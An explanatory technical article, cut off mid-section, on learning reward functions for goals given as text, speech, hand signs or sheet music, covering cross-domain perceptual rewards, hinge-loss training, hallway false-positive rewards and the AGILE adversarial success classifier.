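# Learning rewards for goals given as text, speech or sign language

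## Background: why a spoken or written goal does not come with a reward

A cross-modal reward model is a learned function that scores how well an agent's observations fulfil a goal given in another form, such as a written sentence, a spoken command or a hand sign. Researchers build these models because a reinforcement learning agent learns from numerical rewards, and a goal such as "Go to the blue room" doesn't come with a rule for calculating them. A programmer can write that rule in a line of code for a toy command, but nobody has a practical way to write it by hand for ordinary language or raw sound, so it has to be learned.

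In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the state s of its environment and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training shifts the policy toward actions that led to more reward, without a teacher labeling individual actions as right or wrong.

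*Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) uses a maze with one to three rooms, each green, blue or yellow. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives an image, but its goal arrives in a different modality (form of information), such as a recording of someone saying "Go to the blue room". The image is an observation, while the state is the full condition of the world behind it. The difference hardly matters if the image shows the whole maze from above, but if it came from a camera on the agent's head, an image of a blank wall could have been taken in a dozen different places. Much of the literature writes s for both, treating the image as if it were the state.

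The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the blue room, and γ is 0.9. If the first reward comes on the fifth move and the agent then stays in the room, the return is 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9), or about 6.6. If the first reward comes on the tenth move, the return is about 3.9. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route without a separate instruction to hurry.

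With a single fixed goal, the reward depends on the state alone. Once the command can vary, the same picture should earn 1 under "Go to the blue room" and 0 under "Go to the green room", so the reward needs a second input. This is the goal-conditioned reward R(s, g). In the set-up that *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) takes over from Schaul and colleagues' work of 2015, every goal has its own reward function, the goal stays fixed for a whole episode (one run from start to reset), and the policy receives it alongside the state, as π(a | s, g). Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over goals:

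$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, g)\right]$$

The formula takes R as given. Where R comes from when g is a sentence is another matter.

### Judging the result and finding the way

The reward model R(s, g) and the policy π(a | s, g) are easy to confuse because they take the same two inputs, a state and a goal. If the goal is to reach the blue room, the reward model scores whether the agent is there, and the policy picks the next move. If a wall blocks the corridor, the policy has to change because the old route is gone, but the reward model does not, because an image of the agent in the blue room still shows the goal met. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) built the method in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* on this distinction, with a reward model that learns what the instruction requires and a policy that learns how to achieve it. They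 expected the first kind of knowledge to carry over to new conditions better than the second.

Separating the reward model from the policy also helps in finding faults. Suppose an agent is told to go to the blue room. If it wanders aimlessly, it may have a good reward model and a poor policy. If it walks straight to the green room, its policy may be excellent, and the fault may be a reward model that confuses green with blue. More practice would help only in the first case.

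The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. Two steps before the agent reaches the blue room, the reward is still 0, but the value is already high. Some learned scores that look like rewards are values, because they measure how far the agent is from the goal rather than whether it has met the goal.

### Writing the reward by hand

In the maze, the hand-written reward is 1 if the agent is inside the blue room and 0 otherwise. Edwards and colleagues used this reward as their baseline. It requires the room's coordinates, which differ from one maze to the next because the mazes are random. The agent's picture doesn't give the coordinates as numbers, so the programmer has to get them from inside the simulator, and a robot with a camera in a real building has no simulator. Ending an episode when the agent arrived would also have required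 knowing where the goal was, so Edwards and colleagues reset the maze after 1,000 steps instead.

Besides coordinates, the reward needs a way to connect the word "blue" to one particular rectangle. A lookup table is enough for three commands, but not for commands like "go to the room next to the blue one" or "go anywhere that isn't green". In general, Bahdanau and colleagues write, rewarding an agent for following instructions takes "a full interpreter of the instruction language", a program that can check any permitted sentence against any state of the world.

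Bahdanau and colleagues give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any way, and stray blue blocks can lie anywhere. Even an L of only three blocks on a five-by-five grid can be placed in 64 ways (four in each of the sixteen two-by-two squares), before counting the positions of the other blocks. A programmer could still write a checker for L-shapes, though it would be tedious. Instructions with vague words are harder to check. For example, it is unclear whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide this for their own small test language, and they say they did so arbitrarily. They argued that writing an interpreter for unrestricted language would require first solving the basic problems of language understanding, so they learned the reward from examples of completed instructions.

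### Comparing pictures

Instead of describing the goal in language, we can show the agent a picture of the finished state and reward it for making its own view match. The simplest measure of the mismatch is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. This works badly even when both pictures show the same maze. If the agent appears as a small square on a plain floor, its view differs from the goal picture only where the square is and where it should be. That difference is the same size whether the agent is just outside the target spot or at the far end of the maze, so the reward doesn't reflect progress until the two squares overlap.

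Pixel distance to a goal image can be a poor measure of progress. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) tracked it along a successful run in a task where a point moves around a wall. The distance was noisy but roughly constant until the point had nearly arrived, and it never fell to zero because no two images matched exactly. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) rejects pixel distance because similar arrangements of the world can produce very different images.

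Comparing pixels is meaningless when the goal is a sound. A recording can be turned into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness as brightness. If the spectrogram and the maze image have the same number of pixels, one can be subtracted from the other, but the resulting number has nothing to do with rooms. Hand signs have the same problem. If a photograph shows a hand signing the letter B, for blue, against a dark background, the maze images nearest to it in pixels will mostly be the dark ones.

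Current work on goal-conditioned learning mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that states and goals are the same kind of thing. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives the usual form of the reward, which is 0 if ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε and −1 otherwise. Here φ(s) is what the agent has achieved in state s (the position of a block, say), g is the desired value and ε is a tolerance. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses the state space as the goal space. Both choices are sensible when the goal is a position, but they don't work when the state is a picture of a maze and the goal is a recording of a stranger's voice, because no φ can compute the recording from the picture.

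*Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) was an early attempt to compare unlike images using carefully chosen features. It gave the agent a reward of 1/e^D, where D is the distance between features of the agent's own picture and features of the goal picture. The reward is 1 when the features are identical and shrinks toward 0 as they diverge. The features were histograms of oriented gradients, which divide a picture into cells and record which way the edges run in each. To handle movement, the method first combined an image sequence into one picture, called a motion template, in which recent motion is brighter than older motion.

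This let videos of human faces set goals for the simulated face of a robot called Kobian. Given a human look of surprise, the agent learned to raise the robot's eyebrows and stretch its mouth vertically. For happiness it widened the mouth, although its behaviour had not fully settled by the end of 10,000 episodes. The method depends on a person deciding which differences to ignore. Edge directions and motion leave out colour and texture, which suits carrying an expression from a human to a robot. The same features would fail in the maze, because they can't separate a blue room from a green one of the same shape. Edwards (2019), in *Emulation and imitation via perceptual goal specifications*, a dissertation covering this work and its successors, calls the measure "hand-defined". Edwards and colleagues also pointed out that the formula gives some reward for every picture, however poor the match,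 so an agent may gain by never finishing. They therefore capped the number of steps.

### Embeddings and similarity

The alternative is to learn the features. A neural network can compute an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector), from each input so that related inputs lie close together. One network can embed maze pictures and another can embed recordings. If both produce vectors of the same length, a picture can be compared with a recording without turning the picture into sound.

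The usual comparison is the dot product: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Say the command "Go to the blue room" has the embedding (2, 0, 1), and a picture of the agent in the blue room has (3, 1, 0). The dot product is 2·3 + 0·1 + 1·0 = 6. Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two vectors, √5 and √10, and gives 0.85. It measures only whether the vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three invented ones are enough to show where the measures disagree:

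| Agent's location in the picture | Embedding | Dot product with (2, 0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue room | (3, 1, 0) | 6 | 0.85 |
| Green room | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Corridor | (4, 8, 0) | 8 | 0.40 |

The blue room scores highest by a wide margin under cosine similarity, but the corridor outscores it under the dot product simply because the corridor's vector is long. An agent rewarded by the dot product would do best to stand in the corridor.

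An embedding does not automatically give a good reward. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* rewards its agent by the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image, and reports that the embeddings of an ordinary autoencoder (a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it) often led to no meaningful behaviour. Which images end up close together in the embedding depends on what the network was trained to do. The 2019 work on image embeddings trained its network to output a score that followed γʰ, where h is the number of steps left to the goal. That score is informative all along the route, but it is a value in the sense above, and it changes if someone moves a wall.

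### Matching pictures with spoken captions

Speech research produced a method for learning embeddings across sight and sound. *Unsupervised Learning of Spoken Language with Visual Context* (2016) describes how Harwath, Torralba and Glass tried to build a system that could learn words without transcripts, as children do. They paid online workers three cents a caption to describe photographs aloud, and collected about 120,000 recordings from 1,163 people. They kept only recordings in which Google's speech recogniser detected at least eight words, but the network never received any text.

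The network has two branches. One starts from the features of an image classifier that others had already trained, and maps them to a vector of 1,024 numbers. The other runs a convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, over the caption's spectrogram and produces a vector of the same size. The dot product of the two is the similarity score S. For each true pair, training also draws one wrong caption and one wrong image, and minimises

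$$\max(0,\; S_{\text{wrong caption}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1) + \max(0,\; S_{\text{wrong image}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1)$$

The loss reaches zero once the true pair outscores both mismatches by at least 1. No one labels the words, so the network has to learn that the spoken word "water" tends to go with pictures of lakes, which helps it tell true pairs from mismatches.

On 1,000 test pairs, the best version ranked the right image in its top ten for 31% of captions, compared with 1% for random guessing. It ranked the right image first for only about 7%. Harwath and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, which did worse. Scaling the caption vectors to length 1 helped, but scaling the image vectors too made the results worse, so the length of an image vector apparently carried useful information. The dot product therefore risks the corridor problem in the table, but it is still sometimes worth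 using.

This line of research continues. *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input* (2018) links individual moments of speech to regions of an image, and *Connecting Speech to Words through Images* (Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) builds a vocabulary of spoken words from images and spoken descriptions, again without transcripts.

Image search, however, tolerates more error in the scores than rewarding an agent does. A search only needs the scores to rank the available candidates correctly. An agent adds up the scores from every step, including those for pictures that match no command, which the loss above does not directly limit. Edwards, Sood and Isbell nevertheless adopted the two-branch design and its loss for their maze, with the agent's view as input to one branch and a hand sign or spoken command as input to the other, and used the dot product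 as the reward.

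## Training a reward model on matched states and goals

Edwards, Sood and Isbell called their learned reward a Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward function, or CDPR. "Cross-domain" means that the goal comes from outside the agent's environment, as a hand sign does for an agent in a maze. To train a CDPR, they needed pairs that each matched a picture of the agent having met a goal with the sign, recording or sheet of music that stands for that goal.

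"Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions" (2017) separates a task from a goal. Building furniture is a task, and a chair, a table and a bench are goals within it. One cross-domain perceptual reward (CDPR) covers every goal in the task, whereas a programmer would write a new reward for each piece of furniture. In learning by demonstration, a teacher shows the agent how to do the job, often several times. With a CDPR, the agent gets a single sample of the goal and learns how to reach it on its own. The closest earlier work that Edwards, Sood and Isbell knew of was a system by Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, also from 2017, which matched written instructions to screens from Atari games.

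### Two encoders of the same design

A CDPR keeps the two-branch design of the speech work, with one network, or encoder, f, for the agent's picture and another, h, for the goal. The reward is the dot product of their outputs:

$$R(s, g) = f(s) \cdot h(g)$$

The two encoders have the same architecture but separate weights, so f can specialise in mazes and h in hands. In the maze version, two convolutional layers detect local patterns, the first with 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels and the second with 192 filters of 5 by 5. Each is followed by a pooling layer that keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Two fully connected layers then reduce the result to 400 numbers and then to 100. The music version has fewer filters and a longer final vector of 2,048 numbers.

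Both encoders take pictures as input, so speech has to be converted to a spectrogram. Harwath, Torralba and Glass also treated spectrograms as pictures, but they used an audio branch built for speech. According to the survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021), the first-layer filters in networks of this kind cover the spectrogram's full height of 40 pixels, one per frequency band. They therefore slide only along the time axis and respond differently to the same pattern at high and low frequencies. A CDPR's 11-by-11 filters also slide up and down, as they would over a photograph. The fully connected layers can still identify a pattern's frequency, but they have to learn to do so.

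The design of the audio branch affects results. Harwath and Glass (2017), in *Learning word-like units from joint audio-visual analysis*, used a more elaborate design that put the right photograph in the top ten for 43.1% of spoken captions, against 37.2% for the older design. Edwards and colleagues gave up the chance of such gains to use a network that accepts both handshapes and spectrograms.

### The hinge loss

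Training applies the loss that Harwath and colleagues used for spoken captions to states and goals. Each comparison starts with two pairs drawn at random. Say that one is a picture of the agent in the blue room with the handshape for B, written (sᵢ, gᵢ), and the other is a picture of the agent in the green room with the handshape for G, written (sⱼ, gⱼ). The loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; R(s_j, g_i) - R(s_i, g_i) + 1\big) + \max\big(0,\; R(s_i, g_j) - R(s_i, g_i) + 1\big)$$

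The left-hand term keeps the goal fixed at B and compares the green-room picture with the blue-room picture. The right-hand term keeps the blue-room picture fixed and compares handshape G with handshape B. Each term is a hinge, which is zero when the true pair's reward is at least 1 higher than the other pair's and increases linearly as the difference falls below 1.

Suppose the true pair scores 2.0, the wrong picture scores 1.4 and the wrong handshape scores 0.5. Then

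$$L = \max(0,\; 1.4 - 2.0 + 1) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - 2.0 + 1) = 0.4 + 0 = 0.4$$

The true pair beats the wrong handshape by 1.5, which exceeds the required margin of 1, so that term adds nothing to the loss. It beats the wrong picture by only 0.6, so that term adds the missing 0.4. Gradient descent then changes the weights to raise the true pair's score of 2.0 and lower the wrong picture's score of 1.4. Once the two scores reach, say, 2.2 and 1.2, the loss is zero and these two pairs produce no gradient.

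The loss needs a positive margin, such as the 1 in the formula. Without one, a network that gave every pair the same score would have a loss of zero and never learn anything. With a margin of 1, that network has a loss of 2.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. For example, if we add an entry equal to 3 to every vector from both encoders, every dot product goes up by 9. The three scores become 11.0, 10.4 and 9.5, and the loss is still 0.4. The loss doesn't fix the scale either. Doubling every vector multiplies the original scores by four, to 8.0, 5.6 and 2.0, and the loss falls to zero although the network is no better at telling the rooms apart. A CDPR score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike the 1 and 0 of a hand-written reward, and this matters to an agent that adds up the scores.

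When there are few goals, some commands drawn at random as mismatches will actually match the picture. With three room colours, two pairs drawn at random will share a colour about a third of the time. Unless the program screens out these draws, the loss will lower the score of a blue-room picture with a correct "blue" command. The harm is probably small, since the same command is the match in some draws and the mismatch in others, so the effects should roughly cancel.

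Ilharco, Zhang and Baldridge (2019), in *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech*, found accidental matches when they tested image search. Automatic scoring counts a fitting photograph as wrong if it belongs to another caption, and after asking people to rate the results, they concluded that it substantially underestimates quality. They also got better results with a loss that compares each true pair with many others at once than with the standard triplet loss, which is closely related to the hinge loss above.

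### Making the goals

Edwards and colleagues generated their goals automatically because they first wanted to find out whether the method worked. For sign language, they used the handshape for the first letter of the room's colour, taken from an existing collection of still colour photographs of American Sign Language gestures. For speech, they recorded the command "Go to the [color] room" once per colour, then varied the pitch to produce more samples.

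All the speech in the experiment therefore comes from three recordings. The "new" commands used in testing are the same utterances at a different pitch, with the same pronunciation and pauses. Good results on these commands are evidence that the reward model can handle changes in pitch, but little evidence that it would work with a second speaker, or with the first speaker on another day.

The handshapes are even further from sign language than the recordings are from ordinary speech. A handshape for B is one letter of a manual alphabet, whereas signed languages have their own vocabulary and grammar. They also use movement, the face and the position of the hands, which a still photograph of one letter can't convey. With three colours, the goal encoder only has to sort photographs of hands into three groups, a far easier task than those current sign-language interfaces handle.

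In the second experiment, the agent plays a synthesised piano by choosing one of seven keys, a to g, and a length, either a whole note or a half note. A program turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound, which the agent receives as its observation. The goal is a song, given either as the spectrogram of a synthesised guitar playing it or as an image of its sheet music. Edwards and colleagues used a program to generate random notes and produce both versions of the goal from them.

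The music task has far more goals than the maze. A song lasts four bars. If each bar holds one whole note or two half notes, there are 7 + 49 = 56 ways to fill it, and 56⁴, or nearly ten million, possible songs. The encoders therefore have to learn something about which mark on the page, or which band in the guitar's spectrogram, goes with which piano key, because sorting the goals into a few groups isn't enough.

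Both experiments required pairing each picture with the right goal. Pairing a maze picture with the command for blue requires knowing that the agent is in the blue room, which is the same fact the hand-written reward used coordinates to determine. The simulator supplied this information. With a CDPR, the programmer doesn't have to look up coordinates again for every new maze, but training still requires them. In a real building, a person would have to label the pictures instead.

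### Goal retrieval accuracy

Training an agent from scratch for every goal takes a long time, so Edwards and colleagues introduced a quicker test, goal retrieval accuracy. The reward model scores a state it hasn't seen against the candidate goals, and the accuracy is the share of states for which the correct goal scores highest. They ran the test on 5,000 unseen pairs. The table shows their figures alongside the results of training agents on the same rewards.

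| Goal given as | Retrieval accuracy | Random choice | Agents trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshape | 0.98 | 0.342 | Did well for one room of two |
| Spoken command | 0.986 | 0.342 | Did well for both rooms |
| Guitar recording | 0.904 | 0.002 | High accuracy on one song, lower on the other |
| Sheet music | 0.888 | 0.002 | High accuracy on one song, worse than random on the other |

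Random choice succeeds about one time in three in the maze, as expected with three colours, and about one time in 500 in the music task. Relative to chance, the accuracy of 0.888 for sheet music is arguably more impressive than the result for the spoken command, even though it means about 560 wrong answers in 5,000 rather than about 70.

The test also included a reward that Edwards and colleagues call a state encoding. It needs a target picture from the agent's own environment, and the reward is minus the distance between the embeddings of the current picture and the target. Its retrieval accuracy is necessarily 1.0, because the distance between a picture and itself is zero.

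Goal retrieval accuracy has a weakness as a test of rewards because it compares goals for a fixed state, while an agent compares states for a fixed goal. A reward model can pass the test and still mislead the agent. Suppose the blue-room picture scores 3 with the handshape B and 1 with G, and the green-room picture scores 4 with B and 6 with G. Retrieval is perfect, because each picture scores highest with its own letter. But an agent told to go to the blue room earns 3 per step there and 4 per step in the green room, so it will go to the green room. The hinge loss does penalise this mistake, through the term that compares two pictures under one goal. Neither the loss nor the accuracy test includes pictures that match no goal, such as a view from a hallway.

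### Training agents on the learned reward

Edwards and colleagues used for their agents the deep reinforcement learning network that Mnih and colleagues had built in 2013 to play Atari games. For each task, they chose two goals that the reward model had not seen, and they tested the agent's policy every 100 episodes. In the maze, they measured how much of the episode the agent spent in the correct room. The episode did not end when the agent reached the room, so the agent also had to stay there.

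Agents could start anywhere in the maze during training. In testing, they started in the green room when the goal was the blue room, and in the yellow room of a different maze when the goal was the green room. Agents given the goal as a spoken command did well in both cases, but those given it as a handshape did well only when the goal was the green room. This difference was not predictable from retrieval accuracy, on which the handshape model was less than one percentage point behind the speech model. Edwards and colleagues concluded that nobody should judge a reward by retrieval accuracy alone.

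In the music task, the agent received a reward only at the end of the fourth bar, so it couldn't accumulate reward by staying in a partly correct state. For comparison, a hand-written reward was based on the percentage of notes the agent had played correctly. One test song had five notes (a, b, b, c, d) and the other had six (f, a, e, a, c, e), in a mixture of whole and half notes. On the five-note song, the guitar and the sheet music both led to high accuracy. Both did less well on the six-note song, where the agent trained on sheet music learned a policy worse than random.

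Edwards and colleagues put this down to the extra note, and to sheet music being harder than a guitar recording to match with piano sound. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Two spectrograms of the same tune share a time axis and have similar bands, while sheet music shows the notes as marks on a staff. But difficulty in matching the two would more naturally produce an uninformative reward, and an agent trained on one should play about as well as chance. The agent did worse than chance, probably because the reward was higher for wrong notes. With ten million songs, even rare errors in the reward could cause this. If only one wrong song in a million got a higher reward than the target, there would be about ten such songs, and training is in effect a search for songs with high rewards.

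### Reward in the hallways

To find out why the handshape failed for the blue room, Edwards and colleagues placed the agent at every location in the maze and drew a heat map of the reward it received. For both speech and the handshape, the reward was highest in the correct room. However, the handshape also produced intermediate rewards in the hallways, which an agent could collect without ever reaching the room. These are false positive rewards, meaning rewards for states that don't fulfil the goal.

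A small calculation shows how this can keep an agent from its goal even though the room pays more. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from the experiment. An agent stands on a hallway square that pays 0.3 per step. The blue room pays 1 per step, but it lies 12 steps further on, across 12 squares that pay nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent stays where it is, its return is

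$$0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.9^2 \times 0.3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.9} = 3.0$$

If it walks to the room and stays there, it earns nothing for 12 moves and then 1 per step:

$$\frac{0.9^{12} \times 1}{1 - 0.9} \approx \frac{0.28}{0.1} \approx 2.8$$

Staying is better because the hallway reward, 0.3, is larger than 0.9¹², which is about 0.28. More practice will not fix this, because the agent is already doing the best thing under the reward it has.

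The result depends on the set-up. With 11 empty squares instead of 12, the agent would do better to walk to the room, since 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent more patient, walking would be better for up to 119 empty squares. If every square on the way also gave a reward of 0.3, the agent would lose nothing by walking, and its return would be about 5.0. So a perfect planner gets stuck only where the false reward is uneven. An agent that is still learning can also get stuck in a hallway with uniform reward, if it finds that reward early and rarely gets as far as the room.

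The state encoding also gave intermediate rewards in the hallways. Edwards and colleagues didn't expect this to cause trouble, because the reward is a negative distance and so never above zero, which means an agent can't build up a positive total by going round in circles. I expect this to help less than it sounds, at least for a perfect planner, because the agent can't end an episode early in this maze. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, the room gives 0, the hallway square gives −0.7 per step and the empty squares give −1 each. Staying now returns −7.0 and walking about −7.2, so staying is still better by the same margin as before. Negative rewards may still help an agent that is learning. If its estimates start near zero, any move it hasn't tried looks better than a hallway that keeps giving negative rewards, so it keeps exploring.

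Edwards and colleagues proposed fixing this by training on random states from the environment along with the goal pictures. They left this for future work, so their explanation of the failure is plausible but untested. One could add these states to the hinge loss by treating a hallway picture as a wrong picture for every goal. If the blue room scores 2.0 with the handshape B and a hallway picture scores 1.7, the extra term is 1.7 − 2.0 + 1 = 0.7, and training lowers the hallway picture's score.

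Even then, a room that scores 5 and a hallway square that scores 4 would satisfy the loss, since the gap is 1. That square would give four fifths of the full reward, and three empty squares between it and the room would be enough to keep the agent there, since 0.9³ is about 0.73, less than four fifths. Random states help most if training also teaches the model to give roughly 0 to any state that fulfils no goal. A classifier trained to answer yes or no does this by design.

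### The price of another modality

Edwards and colleagues had to train a separate CDPR for each kind of goal in each task, so two tasks with two kinds of goal each took four reward models. This is wasteful in the maze, because the state encoders in the handshape and speech models both have to learn what it looks like when the agent is in the blue room. The design has no way to share this knowledge between the models.

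Each new model also needs its own set of pairs, and Edwards and colleagues did not examine how many. In a simulator, a program can generate as many as needed, but they noted that if goals were collected from real people, perhaps through crowdsourcing, the method would have to learn from fewer examples. The speech work they built on gives some idea of the quantities involved. Harwath and Glass trained on 214,585 photographs with spoken captions, from a collection with more than 522 hours of speech. Their captions describe all kinds of scenes in free speech, so three fixed commands would surely need far fewer examples, but an agent meant to take orders in ordinary language is closer to their situation than to the maze.

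Synthetic goals can reduce the amount of human data needed, provided that training continues on real examples. Ilharco and colleagues generated speech automatically for collections of captioned images, trained their encoders on it and then continued on a smaller set of human recordings, the Flickr8k Audio Captions Corpus. The share of searches with the right result in the top ten rose to 49.5%, from a previous best of 29.6%. The pitch-shifted commands in the maze correspond to the synthetic speech in the first stage. The later chapters of Edwards's 2019 dissertation turn to different methods, which learn a value function or a policy from sequences of expert observations and don't require knowing which actions the expert took.

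## Training a success classifier against the agent's own attempts

The reward model that Edwards and colleagues trained on fixed pairs gave partial reward in hallways, and its training data contained no hallway pictures to correct this. Bahdanau and colleagues solved this problem with AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), which takes its negative examples from the agent's own behaviour. If the agent lingers in a hallway, pictures of the hallway enter the training data as failures, and their scores fall.

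AGILE's reward model is a classifier. Given a state s and an instruction g, it outputs D(s, g), an estimate of the probability that s fulfils g. The positive examples come from a fixed dataset 𝒟 of instructions paired with goal states. A goal state is a picture of the finished result, so nobody has to demonstrate how to get there. The negative examples come from a replay buffer B, which stores the agent's recent states, each with the instruction the agent had at the time. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

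$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim B}\big[-\log(1 - D(s,g))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D(s,g)\big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds only −log 0.9, or about 0.11, if the state is a goal state from the dataset. If the state comes from the buffer, the same score adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Training therefore pushes the scores of goal states toward 1 and those of the agent's own states toward 0, in four repeated steps:

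1. The agent receives an instruction and acts on it for 15 steps.
2. The program adds the resulting states to the buffer.
3. The reward model trains on 128 goal states and 128 states from the buffer.
4. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each state with D(s, g) > 0.5 and 0 for every other state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (A3C, in these experiments) updates the policy.

The threshold of 0.5 gives the reward a fixed scale, which the hinge loss did not. The agent gets no reward in a hallway that scores 0.3, however long it stays, but a hallway that scores 0.6 gives as much reward as the right room until training lowers its score.

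The "adversarial" part of AGILE comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaving like the expert. Its discriminator compares states and actions for a single task. AGILE's discriminator also takes the instruction as input, so one reward model covers many tasks, and it leaves out the actions, so the agent can reach the goal in its own way.

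### When success counts as failure

AGILE labels every state in the buffer as a failure, including those in which the agent has done what it was told. This hardly matters at first, because the agent almost never succeeds. As it improves, more and more of the negative labels are wrong.

If a state makes up a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, the score that minimises the loss is p / (p + q). Suppose the instruction is to build a square from four blocks, which fits into a five-by-five grid in 16 positions. If the dataset covers all the positions equally, each makes up 1/16 of the positive examples, or about 6%. Now suppose the agent has learned to build the square in one corner, and this result fills 20% of the buffer. Ignoring the rest of the picture, the best score for it is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.2), or about 0.24, so the agent is no longer rewarded for a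 correct square.

Bahdanau and colleagues fixed this with a filter. Before each update, the program ranks the states drawn from the buffer by their score D(s, g), discards the highest-scoring as possible successes, and trains on the remaining fraction ρ, which they call the anticipated negative rate.

If 40 of 100 stored states are successes, labelling all 100 as negatives makes 40 of the labels wrong. With ρ set to 25%, the filter discards the 75 states with the highest scores and keeps the other 25. If the classifier ranks successes above most failures, all 40 successes are discarded and the 25 remaining labels are right. The other 35 discarded states are real failures, and probably near misses, such as a circle two cells above a square instead of one. The classifier learns the most from near misses, so Bahdanau and colleagues warn against making ρ too small.

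The filter stops working once successes fill more than 75 of the 100 places. With 90 successes there are only 10 failures, so at least 15 of the 25 retained labels are wrong. Episodes in the experiments lasted 30 steps, so an agent that finishes in eight moves and then stays put spends 22 steps, or 73%, in a successful state. That is just under the 75% limit, which may be why retaining 25% worked best. The filter also relies on the classifier it is meant to correct. If the classifier gives a wrong state a high score, the program discards that state along with the successes and does not directly correct the error.

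A reimplementation of AGILE needs to draw 512 states to keep 128 negatives at ρ = 25%. The formula in the published pseudocode gives only 171 because it divides by 1 − ρ instead of ρ, apparently by mistake.

### Tying the instruction to the image

The dot-product reward compresses the whole picture into one vector before comparing it with the goal. This is a poor fit for an instruction such as "put a red circle above a blue square", where success depends on where each object is. AGILE's networks combine the instruction with the image features earlier, while those features still form a grid whose cells correspond to positions in the image.

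One version follows the structure of the sentence. It uses neural module networks, which *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced for answering questions about pictures. Each word has a small network, or module, and the program connects the modules in the order the sentence requires. For the red circle above the blue square, the "circle" module processes the image features and passes its output to "red", while the "square" module processes the same features and passes its output to "blue". The "above" module combines the outputs of "red" and "blue", and a final small network turns the result into a score. Training uses only the error in this score, so the "circle" module may not mark exactly the cells that contain circles, and "red" may not keep only the red ones.

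All the modules share the same convolution weights, W. What makes "red" different from "blue" is a method called FiLM, for feature-wise linear modulation, by Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017). A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. FiLM multiplies each map by one number and adds another:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1 + \gamma)\,(W * h) + \beta\big)$$

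Here h is the input, γ and β depend on the word, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When β is 0, a γ of 1 doubles a map and a γ of −1 erases it. *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) points out that this can strengthen, remove or invert whole maps with only two numbers per map. For example, a module for "red" could keep the map that responds to red patches and erase those for other colours.

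Module networks require the grammatical structure of the sentence. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) criticised the early ones for relying on brittle ready-made parsers. Bahdanau and colleagues avoided this problem because their instructions came from a formal grammar that supplies the structure. They also tested a version that doesn't need the structure. It uses an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, which takes the instruction and outputs the values of γ and β for all five layers of an ordinary image network.

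### Results on moving blocks

GridLU is a five-by-five grid in which the agent can walk around, pick up blocks and put them down. The blocks are circles, triangles or squares in red, blue or green, and the agent sees the whole grid as a 56-by-56-pixel image. The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions about which object should be next to which, and on which side. Bahdanau and colleagues programmed the true reward for this task so they could compare AGILE with it.

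AGILE's agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, helped by an extra task of predicting rewards. Without that task, agents trained on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE's. The LSTM version reached 97.5%. With ρ above 25%, the agents learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps, as one would expect if successes were being used as negative examples.

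Surprisingly, the agent learned faster from the learned reward than from the true one. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the reward model's early mistakes helped. In the first 20 million steps, its false positive rate was 20–50%, depending on ρ, so the agent received some reward for states that didn't yet satisfy the goal. As the classifier improved, the reward became stricter. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the benefit depends on the reward model continuing to learn, since a frozen, pretrained model can't correct its false positives.

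The reward model needed many examples. The agent reached 60% with 8,000 goal states, and the best results took more than 100,000, which is over a hundred examples per instruction for a language of a dozen words.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained the agent on 90% of the 990 instructions and tested it on the rest. It did equally well on both sets. Many instructions have the same meaning as another one, for example "a circle above a square" and "a square below a circle", so most of the held-out instructions probably had an equivalent in the training set. This made the test easier, but the agent still had to handle combinations of words it had never received, so it had not simply memorised the instructions.

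#### Shapes without a programmed reward

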